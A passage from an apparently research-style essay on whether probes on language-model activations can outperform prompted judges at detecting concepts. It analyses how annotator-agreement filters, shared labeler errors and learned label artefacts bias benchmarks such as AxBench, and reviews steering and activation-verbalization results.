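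Kappa is also lower for rare concepts, even when annotators are equally accurate. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.81 on a balanced concept, but 0.45 on a concept present in only 5% of texts, because most of their agreement would be expected by chance. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety dataset, shows a milder effect. Two annotators judged whether 500 prompts were harmful and agreed on 94.4% of them, which would give a kappa of 0.89 if the classes were equal. The reported kappa is 0.82 because both annotators judged the same 390 prompts harmful, which raises chance agreement to about 69%. An agreement cutoff therefore removes some concepts because they are rare, even if annotators can recognize them reliably.

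### What annotators have removed

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) labeled 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". While choosing the categories, they removed boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness. Annotators had rarely chosen these emotions or had agreed poorly on them, because they were too similar to others or "too difficult to detect from text". Annotators saw each comment without any information about its author and were instructed to select only emotions they were reasonably confident the text expressed. The annotator agreement reported for the finished dataset is therefore partly a result of removing these categories.

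Later datasets can inherit such exclusions. *EmplifAI* (2026), a collection of Japanese medical dialogues, adopted the same 28 categories, partly because the categories' creators had compared the judgments of three reviewers. Anyone who trains a probe on these dialogues will have no label for boredom, although a patient's boredom or indifference could matter to a doctor.

Researchers also filter individual examples. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for training probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They drafted a definition of each concept, labeled generated examples independently, and revised the definition to include whatever they had relied on in labeling. After two or three rounds, the definition described what the labelers could already recognize.

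Four annotators then labeled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, was 0.75 for both. The researchers kept an example only if all four annotators agreed, or if three did and there was little sign of doubt. This left 360 examples for ambition and 471 for envy. The filter removed ambiguous cases, where a probe's output might have differed from a reader's judgment.

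The researchers used the hand-labeled examples to check GPT-4o, which they prompted to relabel the much larger set of generated texts. On the filtered examples, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time for ambition and 93% for envy. The generated texts came in pairs, one written to contain the concept and one written to lack it, and the researchers kept a pair only if GPT-4o gave its two texts opposite labels. They also removed texts containing obvious words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". This makes the concepts harder to detect with a word search, but GPT-4o could still label every remaining text by reading it.

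The paper rejects using such a classifier as the monitor itself, partly because it could only infer a model's "thoughts" from language. That is a fair reason to want a probe. But the probes learned from the same classifier's labels, so we can't tell from their test scores whether they find anything in the model that the classifier misses in the text.

### How strict the filter is

Researchers sometimes keep a concept even when annotators disagree about it. *PolERo* (2026), a dataset of evasive answers by Romanian politicians, kept a category called Deflection on which agreement was only fair. The pairwise kappa between Deflection and Dodging was 0.26. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.23 between two people who sorted interventions into types such as data provision and factual correction, and treats this as a limitation of the categories. In both cases, though, the disagreement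 seems to come from overlapping categories. An annotator who cannot tell deflecting from dodging can still see that a politician has avoided the question.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied an error in which a model notices a necessary part of a math problem and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers of eleven languages and a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for this error in the same solutions. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether the error was present (kappa 0.093).

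Native speakers could judge the error from text. A second group agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.659 on the cases where they gave a definite answer. Claude had first received a broader definition than the native speakers. When Beesetty gave it their instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases that it labeled definitely. Excluding concepts with low kappa can thus remove one that a clearer definition would have kept, which makes annotator disagreement weaker evidence that the text doesn't show a concept.

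### Reading vectors that start from a word

Many researchers name a concept before they compute a reading vector for it, even though they can compute one from any two sets of texts, seemingly without annotators. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) derived vectors for 500 words by recording a model's activations on the request "Tell me about" followed by each word, and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns. Anthropic started from 171 emotion words, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, and recorded the model's activations as it read the stories.

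This filter is looser than an agreement cutoff because no annotator has to approve the words. A researcher could compute a vector for boredom even though GoEmotions dropped it. But the method leaves out any distinction that nobody can name or describe in words the model can interpret.

Another method is even closer to prompting. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe 2023 work by Zou and colleagues, who prompted the model to identify a named concept in each example and computed a vector from the resulting activations. Those activations may already encode the answer the model would give, so a vector that works could simply be detecting that answer early.

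The prompts don't have to name the concept, as the evaluation-awareness vector described earlier shows, but someone still had to know how to make a prompt look like a test. Directions computed without labels, such as principal components, don't require such knowledge.

Once researchers have a vector for a concept, they can apply it to any text, including texts where readers see no sign of that concept. A vector for fear, computed from stories about frightened people, might give a high score to a calm and polite reply. The vector could be detecting something hidden, or it could be wrong. To find out which, researchers need a label for that reply, and a labeler can't provide one just by reading it.

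### Labels that do not come from a reader's judgment

AxBench labels a response positive because GPT-4o mini was asked to include the concept in it. Wu and colleagues describe no later check by a person or a model that the concept is present. This is an objection to the first premise, because a label based on an instruction does not have to be one that a reader could confirm.

A model could be told to write weather reports while thinking of a secret number, even for half of the reports and odd for the rest. The instruction determines every label, but readers would probably guess the labels no better than chance. If a different model, the subject model, then reads the reports, a probe on its activations would probably do no better, because any information they contain about the label must come from the text. The probe can predict a generated label better than readers do only if the writer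 leaves a trace in the text that the subject model's activations reflect and readers miss.

AxBench has such a trace, apparently by accident. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so the labels also indicate which model wrote each example. A probe trained on these labels can learn the difference in style, but a judge asked about rental equipment gets no help from it. This gives the probe an advantage that has nothing to do with the concept. It may also partly explain why a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well as the prompted judge.

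A writer who follows the instruction usually makes the concept recognizable. If the writer fails, the label is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the positives lack the concept and no negative contains it. A reader who judges every text correctly will rank the other 90% above all the negatives and tie the failures with the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The lost 0.05 comes from wrong labels, and the dataset still contains no concept that the reader can't recognize.

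Researchers who worry about bad labels tend to have a reader judge the examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues relabeled their generated examples because the texts might not match the instructions, which replaced the generated labels with judged ones. Other generated labels require no judgment but are still obvious from the prompt. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) labels a prompt 1 or 0 according to which of two templates it follows, and a reader who had seen both templates should be able to sort the prompts easily.

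Facts about the world pose a different problem for the premise. A researcher could use a sports database to label each name in a list of athletes by whether the person plays basketball. An annotator who doesn't follow basketball would often have to guess, because the name alone doesn't reveal the sport. Feldhus and Kopf mention studies that use predefined concepts from Wikipedia's classes, which would allow the same approach as the sports database.

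Labels taken from a database don't depend on what a labeler can see in the text. They help probes less than one might expect, because the subject model must also have learned the fact. If its activations separate basketball players from other athletes, it learned about those people in training, and for well-known players it can usually output the correct sport when prompted. A probe may have an advantage on obscure players, for whom the model has learned only a vague association. But for most names, a person can look up the answer in the database, and a model that has memorized enough of these facts can give it when prompted.

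Labeled concepts are judgeable by construction only where annotators or a classifier have approved each label, and then only for those readers using that definition. When labels are generated by asking a writer to make a concept present, the concept has a strong tendency to be judgeable. When labels record facts about the world, judgeability depends on what the reader knows.

All of these datasets are subject to a weaker restriction, because somebody had to put the concept into words before collecting the examples. This excludes any direction that separates texts in a way nobody has described, even if a probe could read it accurately. Boredom is still eligible, since "the writer was bored" is a clear sentence even if annotators can't tell whether it is true of a given text.

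## How selection and shared errors favor prompting over probes

Leaving boredom out of a dataset favors prompting only if prompting's performance would have dropped more on boredom than probing's. Labeling can also favor prompting on the concepts that are included, because a prompted model may repeat the labeler's mistakes and because activations add little information about a label that depends only on the text. Either selection or shared errors alone would distort an average.

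### Selecting the concepts that readers find easy

Suppose researchers listed every concept they want to detect and knew the true answer for every text. For each concept, they could measure how accurately a reader, prompting, and probing identify it. Suppose they then built a benchmark from only the concepts for which the reader's accuracy exceeds a threshold. An agreement cutoff selects concepts in much the same way.

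If judgeability and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution across concepts, we can calculate what the threshold does to each method's average. Let J be a concept's judgeability, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A method's accuracy on a concept is then

accuracy = μ + ρσJ + noise

where μ is the method's mean accuracy over all concepts, σ is the standard deviation of its accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between its accuracy and judgeability. The noise averages zero at every level of J, so the threshold affects the mean only through J. It raises the mean of J from 0 to a number called λ:

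mean on admitted concepts = μ + ρσλ

λ = (height of the normal curve at the cutoff) / (share of concepts admitted)

If the dataset includes the top 20% of concepts, the cutoff is J = 0.84. The curve's height there is 0.280, so λ = 0.280 / 0.20 = 1.40.

In an example with invented numbers, prompting accuracy has a mean of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8 with judgeability. Probing accuracy has a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.3 with judgeability.

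prompting: 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 1.40 = 0.862

probing: 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.06 × 1.40 = 0.825

| Mean accuracy (invented) | All concepts | Admitted 20% | Omitted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.750 | 0.862 | 0.722 |
| Probing | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.794 |

Probing scores 5 points higher than prompting over all concepts and about 7 points higher on the concepts that the benchmark omits, but prompting leads by almost 4 points on the benchmark.

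The example gives prompting the higher correlation because a prompted model performs the same task as the labeler. Probing also gets a positive correlation, since a subject model that can't interpret a text has little in its activations to decode. Both values are guesses, because measuring them would require true labels for the omitted concepts, which researchers don't have.

The ranking reverses when λ times the difference in ρσ exceeds probing's original lead. In the example, ρσ is 0.080 for prompting and 0.018 for probing, so λ must exceed 0.05 / 0.062, or about 0.81, which happens when the benchmark includes fewer than about 49% of concepts. If it included only the top 5%, λ would be 2.06, and prompting would score 0.915 to probing's 0.837.

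With some other numbers, selection wouldn't change the ranking. At the 20% threshold, probing would stay ahead if its original lead were 9 points instead of 5, if its correlation with judgeability were above about 0.74, or if prompting's accuracy hardly varied between concepts. With a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, a correlation of 0.8 would raise prompting's mean by only about 2 points. The normal approximation also exaggerates the effect slightly, because it puts about 3% of prompting's scores on admitted concepts above 1, the maximum possible accuracy.

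The benchmark's scores in this example are correct for the concepts it contains. A company that wants to detect requests for help with hacking, which a reader can judge, is not affected by the omission of boredom. But it would be a mistake to generalize from the included concepts to the omitted ones, and how serious a mistake depends on which omitted concepts matter. If every arbitrary direction in activation space counted as a concept, a benchmark would omit almost all of them, but few people would care about most of those omissions.

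### Sharing the labeler's mistakes

The one benefit of a strict threshold is that labelers make few mistakes on the concepts that pass it. But at the 0.60 cutoff for kappa, about 11% of an annotator's labels on a balanced concept are still wrong. Each wrong label lowers the score of any detector that gives the right answer and raises the score of any detector that makes the same mistake.

In another invented example, the labels for a yes-or-no concept are wrong on 10% of texts. A prompted judge is wrong on 12% of texts, and both the judge and the label are wrong on 8% of texts. A probe is wrong on 8% of texts, but its errors are independent of the labeler's, so both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of texts. Because the concept is yes-or-no, a detector agrees with the label whenever both are wrong.

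| Out of 100 texts (invented) | Prompted judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and label both right | 86 | 82.8 |
| Detector and label both wrong | 8 | 0.8 |
| Only the label wrong | 2 | 9.2 |
| Only the detector wrong | 4 | 7.2 |
| Scored as correct | 94 | 83.6 |
| Actually correct | 88 | 92 |

The less accurate detector scores more than 10 points higher. A flawless detector would score 90%, also below the judge, because every wrong label would count against it.

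The judge doesn't need to share nearly so many errors to win. The score in the table is

score = 1 − (label errors) − (detector errors) + 2 × (errors in common)

so the judge draws level with the probe when they have 2.8 points of errors in common. Independent errors would already overlap on 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of texts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which puts such overlaps on a common scale. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance comes from how often each reader is right. For the judge and the labeler, that is 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.804. The observed agreement of 0.94 gives an error consistency of (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69, which is a strong overlap. The break-even point corresponds to only 0.16.

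AUROC has the same weakness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what wrong labels do to it. Let a be the share of texts labeled positive that really are positive, and b the share of texts labeled negative that really are negative. If the labeler's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores once the true answer is fixed, their formula simplifies to

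measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a measured AUROC of 0.86, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured 0.82. Both values move toward 0.5, but the detectors keep the same order as long as a + b is greater than 1. If the labeler's errors correlate with the detectors' scores, the distortion differs between detectors, and their order can change.

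Santilli and colleagues showed this with methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. When they used word overlap to label answers as correct or incorrect, an answer's length was competitive as an uncertainty score with methods designed for the purpose. Length ranked last when they used a language model to label the answers instead. Word overlap penalizes long answers, so it had inflated the results of every method that also penalized them.

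### How much language models' errors overlap

The same detector can get very different scores depending on who provides the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had paid annotators and two language models mark 20 themes in 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Llama 3.1 70B's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes misses and false alarms, was 0.44 against the majority vote of five annotators and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. These themes are open to interpretation, so the two models may share a reasonable interpretation that the annotators didn't have, as well as mistakes. Either way, a researcher who used GPT-4 as the labeler would have rated prompting Llama much higher.

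Having people check the labels made the problem worse. When other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before choosing their own labels, GPT-4's F1 against their majority vote was 0.79, up from 0.47. A dataset whose labels people have reviewed can therefore still contain a language model's errors.

Researchers can isolate models' mistakes by using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. On a leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models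 that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These percentages show that wrong answers coincide, but they don't apply directly to the labeling example. Two wrong labels for a yes-or-no concept are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often the models mislabel the same texts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured something closer to this, finding an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

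Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that wrote the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. For every judge, models whose errors were more similar to the judge's own got higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

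Using several models as labelers may be less accurate than using the best one. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Agreement between language-model labelers is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that errors become more similar as models improve. But better models also make fewer errors. The advantage in the labeling example depends on the share of all texts on which the judge and labeler are both wrong. If that share fell from 8% to 1%, the judge could gain at most 2 points from these shared errors, however similar the remaining errors were.

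Language models are sometimes better labelers than the alternatives. When Santilli and colleagues compared seven automatic ways to decide whether an answer was correct, they found that the ones using language models agreed best with people and were least affected by length. However, they warned that using the same model as both labeler and detector would probably inflate the detector's score.

### What activations can add to a label that depends on the text

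Even with perfect labels, there is a limit to how much a probe can gain over a reader. Proposition 2.1 of *Pando* puts a limit of this kind into mathematical form. An evaluator wants to predict a model's yes-or-no output, Y, on a new input, X. They already have D, a record of the model's answers to other inputs, and V, the model's own explanation of how it decides. A white-box method then adds an output W. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, which also sees X, then

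0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information between Y and W, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 0.693 nats, or one bit.

The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore W. The proof of the upper limit uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable answer. W can therefore raise accuracy only by changing the probability of "yes", and the gain can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits each change to the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average divergence is I.

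In *Pando*, Y is the output of a model with a hidden rule trained into its weights, so W can contain information about Y that isn't in the input. To adapt the proposition to a labeled dataset, let Y be the label of a text and W the subject model's activations, and drop D and V. The subject model computes its activations from the text, using fixed weights, so the activations contain no further information about the label for someone who has the text and knows how labels depend on it. Both I and the possible gain are therefore zero. The same is true of labels that record a writer's instructions, such as the secret numbers behind the weather reports.

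Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the internal vectors of BERT, an early language model, cannot provide more information about a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, than the original sentence does. They concluded that research on probing needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

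Ease of extraction matters because no actual reader is ideal. Suppose the evaluator uses only a reader's score, R(x), rather than everything that could be worked out from the text. The limit still holds because the proof allows any starting information, but I is now the information that the activations add to R(x), which can be well above zero. For example, a reader who can't decode Base64 learns nothing from an encoded instruction, but a subject model that can decode it may have the instruction's topic in its activations.

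*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure such gains. It builds on a theory of "usable" information, meaning information that a specified kind of predictor can extract, and measures how much of it a model's internal vectors contain beyond a baseline. The paper's baseline was a set of word vectors that ignore context. Using a prompted model's answer as the baseline instead would show how much a probe adds beyond prompting.

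The limit excludes very little. A gain of g requires at least 2g² nats, so the minimum for a 5-point gain is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a balanced yes-or-no label. A reader who is otherwise guessing needs almost exactly this much to gain 5 points, since a signal that is right 55% of the time provides about 0.005 nats.

The limit is much too loose for a good reader. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time, with no indication of which answers are wrong, and a probe identifies exactly half of the errors. Accuracy rises to 95%, a gain of 5 points. The probe has provided about 0.129 nats, and the proposition's limit for that much information is a gain of 25 points, even though the reader could gain at most 10.

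It would also be hard to show from data that I is small enough to rule out a useful gain. Researchers estimate mutual information by training predictors, and poor predictors produce errors much larger than 0.005 nats. Pimentel and colleagues point out that their estimate of the extra information in a model's vectors can be negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

The proposition is therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. When a dataset's labels are based on text, a probe can beat a prompted model only by making up for something the prompted model failed to extract from that text. As models get better at reading, they miss less, and a tie becomes the expected result. Such a tie provides almost no evidence about concepts for which the text doesn't determine the answer.

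### What probes learn from the labels

Probes have an advantage too, because they usually learn from the same labeler they are scored against, so their errors are rarely independent of the labeler's. If the labeler makes a systematic mistake, a probe can learn to repeat it, while a judge who has only the concept's definition is marked wrong for answering correctly.

Researchers who want to detect false statements by language models often label an answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a labeler that requires the reference to support everything in the answer will mark a correct answer as false if it contains a true detail that the reference lacks. In a check against 900 human labels, many automatic labelers had strong biases in one direction, and those that used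 the reference in this strict way mostly erred by marking correct answers as false. A probe trained on their labels could easily learn to treat extra detail as falsehood.

More generally, wrong labels are often systematic. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced many of them to mechanical labeling rules and to mistakes copied from one benchmark to another. They also found that some models agreed with wrong labels suspiciously often. Those models may have seen the labels in training. If so, prompting can benefit from learned errors too.

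To see how much this could matter, suppose that 6 of the 10 points of wrong labels in the earlier example come from one learnable rule, and the other 4 are random. These numbers are again invented. A probe learns the rule perfectly and is wrong on 5% of the remaining texts, independently of the labeler. It then agrees with the labels on

6 + (90 × 0.95) + (4 × 0.05) = 91.7% of texts

The original probe scored 83.6%. Learning the labeler's mistake raised the probe's score by 8 points, while its true accuracy fell from 92% to 89.3%. The prompted judge still scores slightly higher, at 94%.

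Probes can also learn the writing habits of whoever generated the texts, such as the difference in style between the two models that wrote AxBench's examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested how readily probes learn such unintended features. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between positive and negative reviews, even among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

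The correlation doesn't have to exist outside the dataset. First-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews. When Klein selected training data in which these words correlated with negative reviews, the probes came to rely on them. Training on data without the correlation mostly removed the effect, though the probes remained somewhat sensitive to food in the restaurant reviews.

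Klein's results show that probes pick up such cues, but they don't show that probes benefit much from them. When Klein chose probes less sensitive to the irrelevant attribute, average AUROC fell by at most 0.012. The probes could already detect the intended concept almost perfectly, so the extra cue could improve detection only slightly.

Probing can add much more when the concept is hard. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied language models that choose the better of two answers. One of its tests, LLMBar, contains pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. On these pairs, 50 models agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, while probes trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%. But the better answer in this test is usually the shorter one, and a classifier that used only length reached 80%. After the researchers removed the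 influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%.

About 16 points of the probes' 39-point advantage thus disappeared along with cues the probes had learned from the labels. The other 23 points are evidence that the activations contained something the models' answers did not reflect, though unmeasured surface features could account for some of those points. Across eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the labels (rank correlation 0.90). Where length was uninformative, the probes had little or no advantage over asking the models about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers.

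Researchers can offset the probe's advantage by giving the prompted model the same labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The models' own answers improved from 55.0% to 72.4% on average, while probes trained on the same number of labels reached 63.4%. But when one larger model was fully fine-tuned with a standard recipe, the probe scored higher, 75.3% to 65.9%. So labels can improve a model's answers more than they improve a probe, depending on how the model is trained on them.

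Training a probe on flawed labels doesn't guarantee a high score when it is tested on similarly flawed labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports probes trained and tested on stored labels that marked some correct answers as incorrect. In all 20 runs of one comparison, the probes scored below a simple rule based on length.

Whether shared errors or training labels matter more in a benchmark depends largely on what the labeler gets wrong and how many examples the probe sees. A rule that affects many texts, such as counting every extra detail as a falsehood, can show up clearly even in a training set as small as AxBench's. An isolated misreading, such as taking one sarcastic sentence literally, gives the probe almost no information about the next sarcastic sentence. But a prompted model trained similarly to the labeler may misread both sentences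 the same way without seeing any labels.

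## What published comparisons of prompting and internal methods show

Labels that come from readers should favor prompting, and training on those labels should help probes. AxBench used readers' labels and trained probes on them, so any large advantage the labels give prompting should appear in its results.

### Detection in AxBench

Wu and colleagues averaged each detector's AUROC over AxBench's four tasks. They also tested most of the methods on steering, which means changing a model's output so that it contains the concept. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

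| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Activations, labels | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Activations, labels | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, labels | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Text, concept description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature picked with labels | Activations, labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Text, labels | 0.914 | not tested |
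| Sparse autoencoder, feature picked by its name | Activations, published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting came fourth in detection, behind three methods that were statistically tied. One of the three was Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. The ranking barely changed when they added enough negative texts to reduce the positives to about 1% of the total.

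The outside judge, GPT-4o mini, had also generated the positive examples, so shared errors may have raised its score. But it was given no labeled examples, had only three possible ratings, and ran at a setting that adds randomness to its answers.

The averages obscure that the probe beat the judge only on the smaller Gemma model, by 0.030 and 0.025. On the larger one, the judge led by 0.007 and 0.001. The judge isn't given activations, so its score depended only on each task's concepts and texts and on chance. That score ranged from 0.910 to 0.943, a wider spread than the average gap of 0.013 between prompting and difference in means, so the choice of concepts could easily decide which method comes first.

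These results are compatible with the argument, which implies only that prompting does better, relative to probes, on concepts readers can judge than on concepts labeling left out. AxBench contains few if any concepts that labeling left out, so its averages can't show this difference.

The bag-of-words result helps explain why the leading methods score so close together. This classifier splits a text at the spaces, counts each word and fits a logistic regression to the counts. It ignores word order and uses no language model, yet it ranked 91.4% of positive–negative pairs correctly, compared with 94.2% for the best method, which used activations. On one task it scored higher than the prompted judge, 0.931 to 0.921.

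Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models. Those biases could include the difference in style between GPT-4o mini's positive examples and Gemma's negative ones, so the result doesn't prove that every concept has words that identify it. But surface features of the text are enough to predict most of the labels, so activations can add little.

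The sparse autoencoder's low average of 0.695 has another cause, mainly that concepts were matched to the wrong features. Each concept came from a feature's published description, and that feature was then used to detect the concept, so a wrong description lowered the score. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to pick the best feature from the same autoencoder, the average rose to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap to difference in means.

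*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a higher AUROC, 0.937, on one of the four tasks, using a different way of dividing up activations. On that task, the autoencoder scored 0.755 with the named feature and 0.911 with the feature picked by labels, and the prompted judge scored 0.921.

### Steering, and the judge that scores it

To steer a model with a reading vector, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten ordinary instructions per concept, chose the best strength on five of them and reported results on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated each output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

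overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An output rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An output with a zero on any rating scores 0.

Prompting clearly outperformed ReFT-r1, scoring 0.894 to 0.543. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that also edits activations, scored 0.741, so the gap between prompting and internal methods depends somewhat on which methods count as internal. The gap also varies with the model and layer. At one layer of the smaller Gemma, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698, but at the later layer of the larger model it scored 0.401 to prompting's 1.072.

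Here the filter acts on the output. A direction might change how a model weighs its options without any effect a reader would notice in a passage of at most 128 tokens. The judge would then rate the concept as absent, and the overall score would be zero. Prompting also suits this test because GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to refer to the concept, even at the expense of answering the question, and then checks whether the output refers to it.

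Steering scores are weak evidence about detection, however, because a direction can track a concept well without causing the model to write about it. The linear probe came second in detection but near the bottom in steering. Using labels to pick autoencoder features raised the detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score.

### A reply that used Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because a language model had named their features. They instead took names from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Using posts from 11 forums, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They matched features to the tags those features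 predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the best 50 pairs.

Features with names from several of the forums steered the larger Gemma about as well as LoRA fine-tuning. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the autoencoders. Prompting still scored higher, although the paper's full title includes the claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting's scores also rose with the new names, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical machine-written description.

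Besides changing the names, Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and autoencoders with fewer active features, set a feature to a chosen value instead of adding to it, and tested 20 instructions per feature. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They describe AxBench as having used one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this may not be a real difference.

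The source of the names explains only part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their old machine-written names and got scores largely in line with AxBench's, so the changes in procedure were probably not enough to produce the gain. The features their method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their old names, so some of the gain came from finding features that steer well.

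The reply hardly reduces the selection effect. The person who tags a post knows what it is about, but tags are meant to help others find it, so most tags name topics that a reader can recognize. Requiring 50 posts per tag also favors popular topics. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced names from a language model with names from people, and both describe things visible in text.

Their examples also show the judge missing a concept that is present. Steering with a feature tagged "training" produced a drawing of a house made largely of the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle. Steering with a feature tagged "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish. The judge rated the concept 0 both times. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate more generously than GPT-4o mini on some of the scales, but the trial showed no clear bias toward any steering method.

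### Methods that translate activations into words

If a language model could read another model's activations and describe them, researchers would not need a labeled dataset for every concept. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations from one token into a second model, the verbalizer, as the verbalizer processes a question or an unfinished sentence. LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of all tokens at one layer.

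Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods with questions such as which currency is used in the country a text mentions. Li and colleagues added a text-only control, in which the same kind of model received the text and the question but no activations.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
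| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did poorly even though it got credit if any of its outputs, one per layer, contained the answer. LIT beat the control on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 vs. 0.76 on Llama), and lost on others, such as which country a food comes from (0.45 vs. 0.58).

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and gave an ordinary Llama the questions with only the reconstruction. Its accuracy also averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, without extracting any information about the subject model's knowledge.

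To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with six attributes each, including a home country and a favorite food, and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched the stereotypes that the names suggested, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. With invented attributes, such as countries that don't exist, both methods scored zero on every question, although the subject model had learned the facts.

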